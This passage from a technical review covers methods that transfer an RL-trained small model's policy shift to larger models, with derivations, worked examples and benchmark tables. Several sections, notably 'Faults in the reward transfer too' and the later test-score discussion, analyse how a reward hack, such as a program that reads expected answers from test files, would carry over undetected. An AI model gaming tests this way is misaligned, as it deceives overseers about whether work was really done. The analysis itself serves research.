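$$q^*(a \mid s_t) \propto q_0(a \mid s_t)\left(\frac{p_1(a \mid s_t)}{p_0(a \mid s_t)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the target multiplies each of its probabilities by the factor by which the proxy's corresponding probability changed, then rescales. At $\lambda = 2$, it uses the square roots of those factors. For whole responses, Feng and colleagues substitute the identity into the corresponding formula and get $q^* \propto q_0\, e^{r/(\lambda\beta)}$. This is the distribution that KL-regularised RL on the proxy's implicit reward would give the target, with a penalty of strength $\lambda\beta$.

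The KL term is essential because the shift depends only on two frozen checkpoints and does not shrink as the target learns it. Without this penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever token has the largest shift. When Fu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, the target's mathematics scores fell to zero.

*On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) uses the same signal, the trained model's log-probability minus its base model's, but stabilises it differently. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) explains that the signal has no natural convergence point. The method therefore subtracts an average from the signal and adds a condition based on the ordinary distillation signal, which falls to zero once the student matches its teacher.

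### How the two implementations work

Feng and colleagues call their version Direct On-Policy Distillation, or Direct-OPD. At each position in a rollout, the method takes the 16 tokens that the target currently finds most likely and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Both proxy checkpoints then supply log-probabilities for those 16 tokens. Each token's weight in the update is its rescaled probability times its shift:

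$$w_t(a) = \bar q_t(a)\, \delta_t(a), \qquad \text{update direction} = \sum_t \sum_{a \in \text{top 16}} w_t(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

plus the gradient of the KL penalty. Updating on 16 tokens at once gives a less noisy estimate than updating only on the token that the target happened to sample. It also confines the signal to tokens that the target might plausibly write, although these can still be tokens that both proxy checkpoints find very unlikely.

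The weight $w_t(a)$ contains the target's probability, which depends on $\theta$. Differentiating through the weight would add terms that do not belong in a policy gradient, so the code uses a stop-gradient to treat the weight as a constant.

Direct-OPD also credits each token only with its own shift. Suppose three successive tokens have shifts of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.7. The first token influenced the two after it, so full credit would be the total of 1.0, but Direct-OPD gives it 0.4. Wu and colleagues confirm that the exact gradient for whole rollouts would use the sum from each token onward, including the later KL penalties. The shortcut still takes some account of later tokens, because a token's shift already reflects how well the proxy model is likely to do after writing it. It doesn't account for any difference between how the proxy would have continued and how the target actually continues.

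Fu and colleagues write their loss over the whole vocabulary, with the KL term inside each token's score and $\lambda$ fixed for the run, while Feng and colleagues adjust the penalty during training. The code for the follow-up by Wu and colleagues, which shares several authors with *Proxy OPD*, uses the top 16 tokens, a stop-gradient and immediate credit, as Direct-OPD does. It also subtracts the average signal at each position, which prevents a constant added to every token's shift from pushing probability into or out of the group of 16 as a whole. Such a constant has no effect on the expected gradient over a full vocabulary, because the probabilities must still sum to 1, but it does not quite cancel over 16 tokens.

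This is simplest when the two models tokenise text the same way. Fu and colleagues assume a common vocabulary, but Wu and colleagues also transfer between models with different tokenisers. They map the target's tokens to the proxy's through the plain text and discard those that do not align.

### Why ordinary distillation moves the target too far

On-policy distillation (OPD) is the older and simpler way to reuse a trained model. The target again writes its own rollouts, but training moves its token probabilities towards those of the trained proxy, $p_1$. The signal for token $a$ is $\log p_1(a \mid s_t) - \log q_\theta(a \mid s_t)$, and Fu and colleagues rewrite it by adding and subtracting the two starting policies:

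$$\log\frac{p_1}{q_\theta} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}}_{\text{policy shift}} - \underbrace{\log\frac{q_\theta}{q_0}}_{\text{target's change so far}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_0}{q_0}}_{\text{base mismatch}}$$

Without the base mismatch, this would be the transfer objective with $\lambda = 1$. The mismatch is the difference between the two models before RL, so it does not depend on the reward. If RL had not changed the proxy model, the policy shift would be zero everywhere, but OPD would still pull the target towards the untrained small model.

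Suppose the target model starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) at a position where the proxy model makes the move described earlier.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy model before RL | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Proxy model after RL | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Policy shift | −0.69 | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| Target model at the start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Base mismatch | −0.34 | +0.41 | +0.69 |
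| OPD signal at the start | −1.03 | +1.10 | +0.41 |
| Target after policy-shift transfer, λ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Target after policy-shift transfer, λ = 2 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Target after OPD | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

For $\lambda = 1$, the proxy's probabilities changed by factors of 0.5, 2 and 0.75. Multiplying the target's probabilities by these gives 0.35, 0.40 and 0.075, and dividing by their sum, 0.825, gives the row in the table. For $\lambda = 2$ the factors are 0.71, 1.41 and 0.87.

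The methods affect token 3 differently. RL lowered its probability in the proxy model from 0.20 to 0.15, but OPD raises it in the target from 0.10 to 0.15 because the untrained proxy already gave it twice the target's probability. OPD therefore transfers the small model's original preference for token 3, which RL was reducing. Policy-shift transfer lowers the token's probability slightly at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 2$, the probability barely changes despite the negative shift, because after rescaling, the change depends on how the token's factor compares with the weighted average, and its factor of 0.87 almost equals that average.

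The mismatch is most harmful when the target is already the better model. When Feng and colleagues used OPD to distill a trained 1.5B model into a 7B model that was already better at competition mathematics, the 7B model's performance fell to about the 1.5B model's level.

OPD is still a reasonable choice when the proxy and target begin with identical policies, because the mismatch is then zero and OPD gives the same result as policy-shift transfer at $\lambda = 1$. More generally, Wu and colleagues describe OPD as the special case of the transfer objective in which the target's own starting policy replaces $p_0$. For intermediate cases, *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) defines a diagnostic. It splits the OPD signal into two parts, the trained teacher minus its base and the base minus the student, and divides the size of the second part's gradient by the size of the first's. A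 high ratio means that much of the update comes from the gap between the student and the teacher's base rather than from what the teacher learned.

### Earlier uses of the same ratio

The identity became widely known through direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO uses the same preference pairs as a reward model, but it replaces each reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta$ times a log-ratio:

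$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

The $\log Z(x)$ term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Developers can then use DPO to fit the policy to the preferences without a separate reward model. Feng and colleagues describe their method, Direct-OPD, as the same identity in reverse, since it starts with a trained policy and derives a reward from it.

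Emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell et al., 2023) and proxy-tuning (Liu et al., 2024) transferred the ratio between models of different sizes. Both leave the large model's parameters unchanged. As it generates text, they add the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model's logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, to the large model's logits. Adding the full difference produces the $\lambda = 1$ distribution at each token, so the target in the example would sample from (0.42, 0.48, 0.09) without any training. However, three models have to run for every token generated.

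*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) moved the ratio into training. It aligns a small model and uses $\beta$ times that model's log-ratio as the reward for a larger one. A single coefficient controls both how strongly the larger model optimizes this reward and how close it stays to its starting policy. Fu and colleagues note that the method fits log-ratios for whole responses on a fixed dataset. Direct-OPD and Proxy OPD instead compute the ratio token by token on text that the target has just written, so the signal covers the target's current mistakes. However, the proxy checkpoints must then score text unlike their own, where the ratio is least reliable.

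### Faults in the reward transfer too

Nothing in the identity refers to the intended objective. Suppose the training reward is the intended value plus an error, $r = r_{\text{int}} + e$. After a transfer the target's policy is proportional to

$$q_0\; e^{r_{\text{int}}/(\lambda\beta)}\; e^{e/(\lambda\beta)}$$

so the error gets exactly the same amplification as the part that the developers wanted. Suppose token 2 in the example is the start of a program that looks up the expected answers in the test files, and the proxy model doubled its probability because the tests paid for it. None of the numbers change. The target's probability of starting that program rises from 0.20 to 0.48, and no step of the procedure gives anyone a reason to look.

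In the image experiments by Xie and colleagues, each transfer reproduced the specific improvements its reward had trained. They paired a 2.5-billion-parameter image generator with each of three versions of it, trained by RL on different rewards, and used each pair to steer a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. The pair for a model of human preferences gave the images richer lighting and texture, the pair for a test of composition corrected the number and arrangement of objects, and the pair for text recognition made the writing legible. Neither these rewards nor the rule-based checkers in the language-model experiments contained a deliberate fault, so the experiments did not test the algebra's prediction that a reward hack would also transfer.

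The prediction covers only hacks that the proxy learned. A hack that the proxy never produced has almost no probability under either checkpoint, so its shift is mostly noise, and the transfer doesn't reliably make the target more likely to use it. Direct RL on the target with the same reward would reinforce that hack as soon as the target sampled it. A target that stays honest after a transfer is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if trained directly on the original reward.

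## How well the direction carries over to larger models

The algebra of policy-shift transfer works for any pair of proxy checkpoints, even if applying the difference between them wouldn't improve the target, so it can't show whether RL moves a small model and a large one in the same direction. The most direct test is to train both and compare their shifts.

### Token-by-token agreement

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Fu and colleagues made this comparison with two models from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They used GRPO to train the 1.7B model on mathematics for 500 steps and the 8B model for 400. They then sampled 2,048 responses from the 8B model as it was before RL and calculated how much RL had changed each token's log-probability in each model. They used the 8B model's shift as the reference because it shows the effect of training the target directly.

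The proxy's policy shifts had a median within-response Pearson correlation of 0.637 with the reference, compared with 0.465 for the signal that ordinary OPD would give. The median Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the tokens, was 0.319 for the policy shifts and 0.287 for OPD.

If anything, the comparison favours OPD, because the OPD signal and the reference both subtract the untrained 8B model's log-probability. A token with low probability under that model raises both, which tends to make them correlate even if the proxy has learned nothing relevant. The policy shift shares no term with the reference, so it doesn't have this advantage.

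The gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations probably arises because RL changes a few tokens much more than the rest. Suppose that in a 100-token response, RL lowers the log-probability of the same 10 tokens by 2 in both models. It changes the other 90 by small amounts that are unrelated between the models, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Pearson correlation is then about 0.98, because the 10 large changes dominate it. The Spearman correlation is only about 0.27, because it uses only the tokens' ranks, and the order of the other 90 is random.

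Real RL runs do seem to change few tokens. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fed responses from an RL-trained 32B model, token by token, to the same model before RL. The pre-RL model's top choice matched the next token 95.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, a typical response of about 660 tokens contains roughly 30 that were not the pre-RL model's top choice.

The high Pearson correlation could also come from just a few tokens with very large shifts, and these might be formatting tokens rather than steps in an argument. Recalculating the correlation without the most extreme tokens would help test this explanation.

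In a typical response, the correlation of 0.637 means that the proxy's shift linearly explains about 41 per cent (0.637²) of the variance in the target's shift. Some of the remaining 59 per cent is noise, because GRPO learns from random samples and even two runs on the same 8B model with different seeds would disagree. The rest may be a real difference between what the two models learned. Comparing a second 8B run with the first would show how high the correlation could go given this noise.

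The measurement would also largely miss behaviour that the 8B model picks up only during RL, because the responses came from the model before training and would contain little or none of it.

A correlation also does not show how strongly to apply the shift, since doubling every value leaves both coefficients unchanged. Fu and colleagues had to find the strength by trial. With the 1.7B proxy, $\lambda = 0.5$ reduced the target's score to zero on all eight mathematics test sets. The average was 27.5 at $\lambda = 1$, peaked at 37.0 at $\lambda = 1.5$ and fell to 33.6 at $\lambda = 2$. The 4B proxy did best at about $\lambda = 1.1$, with an average of 45.2. The smaller proxy's shift was useful only with a stronger penalty to hold the target near its starting policy.

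### Gains in an 8B target

Fu and colleagues also trained separate proxies on code and instruction following, and transferred each shift to the 8B model. They chose $\lambda$ from preliminary experiments in mathematics and used the same value for the other two domains. The scores below are percentages, averaged over four competition sets for mathematics and three test sets for code.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
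|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B proxy, before and after RL | 8.5 → 25.5 | 12.1 → 29.0 | 21.7 → 46.3 |
| 4B proxy, before and after RL | 16.0 → 46.5 | 21.0 → 29.9 | 29.4 → 56.1 |
| 8B target before training | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 8B after OPD from 1.7B | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| 8B after policy-shift transfer from 1.7B | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 8B after OPD from 4B | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| 8B after policy-shift transfer from 4B | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |
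| 8B after 400 steps of direct RL on mathematics | 44.5 | – | – |
| 8B after joint OPD from three 1.7B proxies | 28.7 | 33.0 | 36.2 |
| 8B after joint policy-shift transfer from three 1.7B proxies | 37.8 | 41.0 | 38.8 |

Policy-shift transfer improved the target in every case. In five of the six single-domain transfers, the target's gain differed by less than 2.5 points from the proxy's gain from its own RL. This explains why the smaller proxy worked better for code. RL had raised the 1.7B model's code score by 16.9 points and the 4B model's by only 8.9, perhaps because the 4B model trained for 300 steps and the 1.7B for 500.

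The exception is instruction following with the 1.7B proxy. The proxy gained 24.6 points and the target only 14.5, which left the target 2.6 points behind ordinary OPD. The trained proxy was far better than the untrained target at this task, so copying it outright did less harm. The value of $\lambda$ chosen for mathematics may also have been too cautious here.

Part of policy-shift transfer's advantage over OPD in mathematics comes from the KL penalty rather than from subtracting the proxy's starting policy. When Fu and colleagues gave OPD the same penalty, with $\lambda = 1.5$, its score on AIME 2024 (a set of 30 problems from an American school competition) rose from 41.0 to 46.2, compared with 50.8 for policy-shift transfer. The penalty accounts for about half of the original gap on AIME 2024 and about two thirds on AIME 2025.

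The 4B transfer's lead over direct RL is also less secure than the averages suggest. Direct RL did better on both years of AIME, by 2.7 and 1.1 points, and the 4B transfer was ahead only on two sets from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, by 4.4 and 11.0 points. In a separate comparison of training curves, Fu and colleagues conclude that RL on the 8B model produces a better signal than RL on either proxy in a similar number of steps. The 4B proxy needed 1,200 steps of RL before its transfer finished slightly above the direct run.

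Small proxies seem to be worse at finding a good direction than at representing one. Fu and colleagues transferred the 4B model's shift to the 1.7B model, then transferred the resulting change in the 1.7B model to the 8B target. The target scored 43.9 in mathematics, compared with 47.5 after direct transfer from the 4B model and 36.6 when the shift came from the 1.7B model's own RL.

The highest mathematics score, 52.5, came from an older pair of models, Qwen2.5-7B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. But Skywork's developers used several training methods and datasets, so the difference between the two checkpoints reflects more than a single reward. The step from 7B to 8B is also too small to show much about scale.

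In the joint experiments, the 8B model learned from three 1.7B proxies in alternating batches, one for each domain. Mathematics and code improved slightly compared with separate transfers, but instruction following dropped from 45.1 to 38.8. With OPD, the score fell further, from 47.7 to 36.2, so the problem is not specific to policy shifts. Fu and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the proxies may explain the drop. On the same text, the trained mathematics and code proxies agreed on about 94 per cent of sampled tokens, while the instruction-following proxy agreed with either of them on only 78 per cent. Whatever the cause, a shift that helps on its own may help less when combined with others.

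Whether the method saves computing time depends on how often developers reuse the shift. Transfer from the 4B proxy took about 25 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 165 hours for direct RL on the 8B model. But the 500 steps of RL on the 4B proxy had taken 193 hours, because each step was only 6 per cent faster than on the 8B model. The proxy route was therefore slower in total for a single target. It becomes faster from the second target, or from the fourth if the proxy trains for 1,200 steps.

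### Targets that start ahead of the proxy

Before training, the 8B model in those experiments scored only slightly higher than the untrained 4B proxy and far below the trained one. Feng and colleagues set a harder test, in which two of the three target models already scored higher than the trained proxy. Their proxy pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after RL. JustRL-1.5B scored 51.3 on AIME 2024 and 37.5 on AIME 2025.

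| Target | AIME 2024, before and after transfer | AIME 2025, before and after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Qwen3-4B started 21 points above the trained proxy on AIME 2024 and gained another 5. This is good evidence that the difference between the checkpoints contains something useful to a stronger model, because copying the proxy's overall ability couldn't have produced the gain. OPD, by contrast, cut R1-Distill-7B's AIME 2024 score from 56.7 to about 50.

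A second proxy pair, from a different training pipeline, produced a shift that also improved R1-Distill-7B, but by only 4.9 points, compared with 6.4 for JustRL's shift. The second pair's trained model, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, scored 72.5 on AIME 2024, much higher than JustRL, so a stronger proxy does not necessarily supply a better shift.

Feng and colleagues next compared transfer with direct RL for the same number of steps. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with RL, saved checkpoints at 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 steps, and transferred each shift to R1-Distill-7B. The shift from the 300-step checkpoint was weaker than those from 900 steps onwards. Transfers from the checkpoints at 600 steps and later scored higher on AIME 2025 than direct RL on the 7B model did after a comparable time. In another test, transferring the shift from 100 steps of RL on Qwen3-1.7B brought Qwen3-4B to 63.5 per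 cent on AIME 2025, the same as direct RL on the 4B model.

This conflicts with the training curves from Fu and colleagues, in which direct RL on the larger model did better with a similar number of steps. The choice of target model may explain the difference. R1-Distill-7B had already learned long-form reasoning from a much stronger model and may have had less to gain from its own exploration, whereas the Qwen3-8B model in the other experiment started at only 24.4 on AIME 2024. Poorly chosen settings for the direct run would also make transfer look better by comparison. The two teams worked independently on nearly the same objective, so their agreement that the policy shift usually beats OPD is stronger evidence than either result alone. It remains unsettled whether transfer can match direct RL for the same number of steps.

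Following the proxy's direction further doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues normally trained on the first 2,000 tokens of each response. After 40 steps, this changed the target's token preferences throughout responses of about 16,000 tokens. Training on 6,000 tokens moved Qwen3-1.7B further in the proxy's direction but gave a lower AIME score, 45.6 against 48.8. When they varied the KL penalty, accuracy sometimes fell as the average policy shift on the target's responses rose. The implicit reward can therefore be overoptimised too, even when the original checker was sound.

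### Letting the small model explore

Kwon, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoDistill-GRPO*, kept the training reward but took away the larger model's own exploration. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the same time on responses that the 1.5B model wrote. A checker scored each response, and both models learned from the result. Because the 7B model had not sampled the text itself, its update weighted each token by the ratio

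$$\frac{\pi_{\text{7B}}(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{1.5B}}(a \mid s_t)}$$

which corrects for tokens that the small model writes more or less often than the large one would. GRPO's usual clipping prevents the largest ratios from dominating the update. The 1.5B model also received a bonus for writing text that the 7B model found likely, which kept the two distributions closer together.

Training on the small model's responses raised the 7B model's average on four mathematics test sets from 42.8 to 53.7. Standard GRPO, in which the 7B model learned from its own responses, raised it to 57.9. The first gain was about 72 per cent of the second. Adding a short period of standard GRPO after training on the small model's responses brought the average to 57.3. Each training step took 18 per cent less time, but this figure excludes the extra responses that the full method samples and the final period of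 standard GRPO.

This experiment helps separate two reasons a proxy might fail, although it did not transfer a policy shift. The 7B model could learn most of what it needed from text that a much smaller model could write. The remaining gain seems to depend largely on responses that the 7B model has to find for itself.

### How the size ratio matters

In all these experiments, the target had 8 billion parameters or fewer and was less than five times the size of the proxy. Ouyang and colleagues tested larger size ratios with RAST, a form of proxy-tuning that leaves the target untrained and applies to it the shift that RL produces in a small model. Most of the tests used Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B. RL-trained versions existed at every size, so Ouyang and colleagues could calculate a recovery rate, the share of the accuracy gain from direct RL that the small model's shift achieves.

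The table gives the average recovery rate over six mathematics test sets. The first row uses rates recalculated from the published scores, because one printed rate, for the 32B target, does not match its scores.

| Source of the shift | 7B target | 14B target | 32B target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 37% | 27% |
| 7B | – | 84% | 63% |
| 14B | – | – | 85% |

For a given proxy, the recovery rate falls as the target grows. The 1.5B shift recovers 45 per cent of the gain in the smallest of the three targets and 27 per cent in the largest. These rates are low partly because the test prompts differed from those in the 1.5B model's RL run, but the mismatch was the same for all three targets, so it doesn't readily explain the decline. The exact rates are less reliable than the trend, because the untrained models always chose their most likely token while the others sampled at random.

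In the abstract of *RAST* (NeurIPS 2025), Ouyang and colleagues hypothesise that RL's changes to token probabilities are "largely model-size invariant". The table supports only a weak version of this hypothesis, since the 1.5B shift worked less well than the 14B one. They also suggest that a large gap in ability between the proxy and the target may hinder transfer. The match of over 95 per cent between trained and untrained models shows that RL changes few tokens in each model, but it is not evidence of invariance, because the changed tokens could differ between models. In a more relevant test, which compared the shifts across sizes, recovery was higher where the shifts pointed in more similar directions.

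Accuracy also carried over better than behaviour did. With the 14B shift, the 32B model recovered 95 per cent of the accuracy gain from RL on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Ouyang and colleagues then repeated their token-matching test on problems from that set, with RAST applied to the untrained 32B model. This raised its match with the RL-trained model's text only from 95.2 to 96.4 per cent, removing about a quarter of the disagreement. When both models had many attempts at each problem, the model using the 14B shift solved at least as many problems as the RL-trained one. Two models can therefore reach similar accuracy with noticeably different distributions over responses, so matching accuracy is weak evidence that they would hack a reward in the same way.

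The largest target model in these tests was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which received a shift from the 8B model in the same family. Its score rose from 26.2 to 33.1 on MATH500 and from 56.1 to 82.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its scores on the other four test sets rose by between 1.2 and 4.4 points. The 8B model's RL training used problems from the MATH and GSM8K collections, which may explain why scores on those two tests rose most. The test included no RL-trained 70B model, so the recovery rate is unknown.

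### Passing on text to much larger models

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the only experiments here with targets of several hundred billion parameters. Its method passes on reasoning as text, which also works between models with different tokenisers. During training, a small model and a frozen copy of it take turns adding to a chain of reasoning, and the frozen copy writes the final answer. If the answer is correct, RL reinforces the small model's contributions. A larger model then replaces the frozen copy. The larger model is not trained, but the small model has to keep running alongside it.

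The smaller test paired a Qwen3-1.7B helper with a Qwen3-4B target. It used 128 mathematics and 128 logic questions, which the researchers had also used to select the helper's checkpoint.

| Helper for Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Untrained 1.7B model | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.7B model after ordinary RL | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| 1.7B model after Allspark training | 96.1 | 82.8 |

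Allspark training did not measurably improve the 4B model, since the gain in logic was only two questions and the loss in mathematics was one. Ordinary RL raised the small model's own mathematics score from 81.3 to 89.8, but the trained model was a worse helper in mathematics than the untrained one. As with OPD, a small model that improves at a task can still make a stronger model worse when it contributes its own reasoning.

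In the larger test, the helper was Inkling-Small, a mixture-of-experts model with 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any token. The target, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, so it is only about 3.5 times as large. On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with three attempts each, Inkling's best accuracy rose from 78.1 to 81.6 per cent. The same helper raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from another developer, by 11.5 points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points with a medium reasoning setting and 5.2 with the full one.

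Some of these large gains may not come from what the helper learned. The baseline for Kimi and Nemotron was each target working alone, so the comparisons don't show how much an untrained helper would have added. The joint procedure also ended the reasoning and prompted for an answer when the models ran out of space, whereas a target working alone had to start its answer unprompted. That rule would help a model that reasons for too long, whatever the helper wrote.

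### Test scores close to the training reward

Nearly all of these experiments test for the same kind of success that they reward in training. In mathematics, the checker rewards correct final answers during RL, and the test counts correct final answers to other problems. For instruction following, Fu and colleagues split one dataset, using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. Testing on new problems shows whether an improvement generalises, but it cannot reveal a flaw in the scoring when training and testing use similar scoring.

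This matters much more for the pass-rate reward in code than in competition mathematics, where a correct answer is most of what the developers want. If a hack of weak unit tests carried over with the shift, it would count as a successful transfer on a benchmark with similar tests.

One of the RAST experiments comes closer to an independent check. Ouyang and colleagues applied a 7B model's code shift to a 14B model and tested the resulting model on HumanEval+, which has up to 80 times as many test inputs as HumanEval. The score rose from 82.3 to 85.4 per cent, a gain of about five of the 164 problems. Stricter tests catch more incorrect programs, but the average could still rise slightly even if the shift introduced a few new hacks. To find those, someone would have to read the programs that passed the original tests and failed the added ones.

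## Choosing the proxy model, the reference and the target

Most of the transfers so far were made by subtracting a small model's pre-RL checkpoint from its post-RL checkpoint and applying the difference to a larger model. The formula also allows other pairs in the subtraction, such as two models that differ in size instead of training, or that come from different generations. Wu and colleagues tried many such combinations to see which ones work.

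The expert is the model with the skill worth passing on. The reference is the model subtracted from it, and the target learns from the difference. All the models came from two generations of the Qwen family, Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen3. The mathematics scores are averages over eight sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The KL weight $\lambda$ was 1 throughout.

### What separates the expert from the reference

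The table shows the results for one target, Qwen3-8B, which scored 18.4 before any transfer. The score gap is the expert's score minus the reference's.

| Expert − reference | Main difference | Score gap | Target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-7B − Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 42.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after RL − Qwen3-1.7B | RL and size | 35.8 | 25.9 |
| R1-Distill-7B − Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 24.6 |
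| Qwen3-4B after RL − Qwen3-4B | RL | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning − Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after RL − Qwen3-1.7B | RL | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B − Qwen2.5-7B | Generation | 16.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B − Qwen3-1.7B | Size | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-14B − Qwen3-4B | Size | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B − Qwen3-4B | Size | 0.6 | −1.0 |

In the first six pairs, the expert had extra training on the task, and the target gained 9.78 to 32.23 points. In the other four, which Wu and colleagues class as differences of scale, the target's score changed by −1.03 to 8.23 points. They conclude that a stronger model is not automatically a better source, and that differences due to size alone transfer weakly or unreliably.

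The conclusion about size still holds, but it rests on two comparisons, because three of the four pairs provide little evidence about size. The pair with the 8.23-point gain contains two models of nearly the same size from different generations. The 14B and 4B models scored almost the same on these tests, so there was little to transfer. In the last pair, the expert is the target itself, so the transfer could only exaggerate how Qwen3-8B already differed from Qwen3-4B. The remaining evidence comes from the 4B–1.7B pair and a 14B–1.7B pair in the paper's appendix, where the score gap was 10.6 points and the target gained 3.1. In these two pairs the target gained 38 and 30 per cent of the score gap, compared with 60 to 100 per cent for the task-trained pairs.

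Wu and colleagues also checked whether the task-trained pairs do better only because they imply a larger change in the target. With Qwen3-1.7B as the reference, the trained and untrained 4B models implied changes of similar size, with KL divergences of 0.35 and 0.42. The trained model produced a gain of 25.9 points and the untrained one 3.4, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result.

Two of the task-trained experts came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. One of them, a Qwen3-4B model, learned from 14,716 correct solutions that Skywork-7B had written. The target gained as much from the difference between this expert and its reference as the expert did from its fine-tuning. A successful transfer is therefore evidence that the expert learned something useful from some form of training, but only indirect evidence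 about a reward.

### What a correlation of 0.96 supports

Across the ten pairs, the score gap and the target's gain have a Pearson correlation of 0.96. A developer who has several candidate pairs and wants to improve Qwen3-8B at mathematics therefore has good reason to try the pair with the largest gap first.

The evidence doesn't support much more than that. With ten independent pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.84 to 0.99, but these pairs are not independent, because several share a model. The correlation also depends partly on the contrast between pairs with almost no gap and pairs with a large one, and among the six task-trained pairs it is about 0.90.

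All ten pairs had the same target, so a developer can't use the correlation to predict the result for a different one. The 4B pair that raised Qwen3-8B's score by 26.8 points lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 1.7. A developer can also widen the gap without improving the transfer by subtracting a weaker reference. Replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-1.7B as the reference for the trained 4B expert widened the gap by 8.9 points but reduced the target's gain by 1 point.

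Both quantities also come from the same tests, so a pair that transferred a hack would fit the trend perfectly.

### How the reference filters the signal

Subtraction removes whatever the expert and the reference have in common. Suppose RL raises the probability of a useful token from 5 per cent to 30 per cent in the first 100 steps, and to 37 per cent by step 500. The log-probability shift at step 500 is ln(37/5), or 2.0, when measured from the model before RL, but only ln(37/30), or 0.2, when measured from the checkpoint at step 100. The expert is the same in both cases, but the second signal leaves out most of what it learned.

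In this comparison by Wu and colleagues, the expert was Qwen3-4B after 500 steps of RL, and the target was Qwen3-8B. Overlap in the table is the average share of the expert's 16 most likely next tokens that are also among the reference's 16 most likely.

| Reference | Reference's score | Overlap with expert | Target's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after 100 steps of RL | 39.9 | 0.916 | 9.62 |
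| Qwen3-4B before RL | 17.8 | 0.839 | 26.84 |
| Qwen3-8B before RL (ordinary OPD) | 18.4 | – | 23.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B before RL | 8.9 | – | 25.85 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.0 | 0.625 | 29.09 |

Using the early-RL checkpoint as the reference cut the gain by almost two thirds. The other four references gave gains within about 5 points of each other, and the best was a model from another generation that wasn't an ancestor of the expert. The reference doesn't have to be an ancestor, as long as it lacks the skill the developers want to pass on.

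The same arithmetic would apply to a hack. If the proxy model learned to copy expected answers in its first 100 steps, subtracting the step-100 checkpoint would remove most of that behavior along with the useful early learning, but it would leave in a hack that appeared later. None of the experiments tested this.

The score gap is a poor measure of how much remains after subtraction. Between steps 100 and 500, the 4B model's score rose by 4.8 points, and transferring that change gave the target 9.6 points. Between steps 500 and 1,200, it rose by 5.4 points, and transferring that change gave the target 25.0 points. The later change covered more training and altered more of the model's likely tokens (an overlap of 0.869, against 0.916). RL can evidently keep changing a policy substantially after its scores begin to level off.

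Training the expert for longer still brings diminishing returns. With the pre-RL checkpoint as the reference, experts from steps 100, 500 and 1,200 raised the target's score by 22.4, 26.8 and 28.2 points. The step-1,200 expert had itself gained 32.3 points, so some of its improvement did not reach the target.

At the token level, subtraction mainly removes stylistic preferences. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, measured the gap between a teacher's log-probabilities and a student's on mathematics responses. The average gap was 3.5 times as large at style positions as at mathematics positions, so much of the ordinary OPD signal trains the student to sound like the teacher. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* gives an example of a deliberately wrong answer, in which water cooled from 5°C to −5°C turns into steam. The OPD signal was positive on the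 words "into steam" because the teacher gave them a low probability and the student gave them an even lower one. The teacher's log-probability minus that of its own base model was negative there, which is the right sign. A language model generated this example and two other simple ones, and the researchers edited them for clarity, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it matters.

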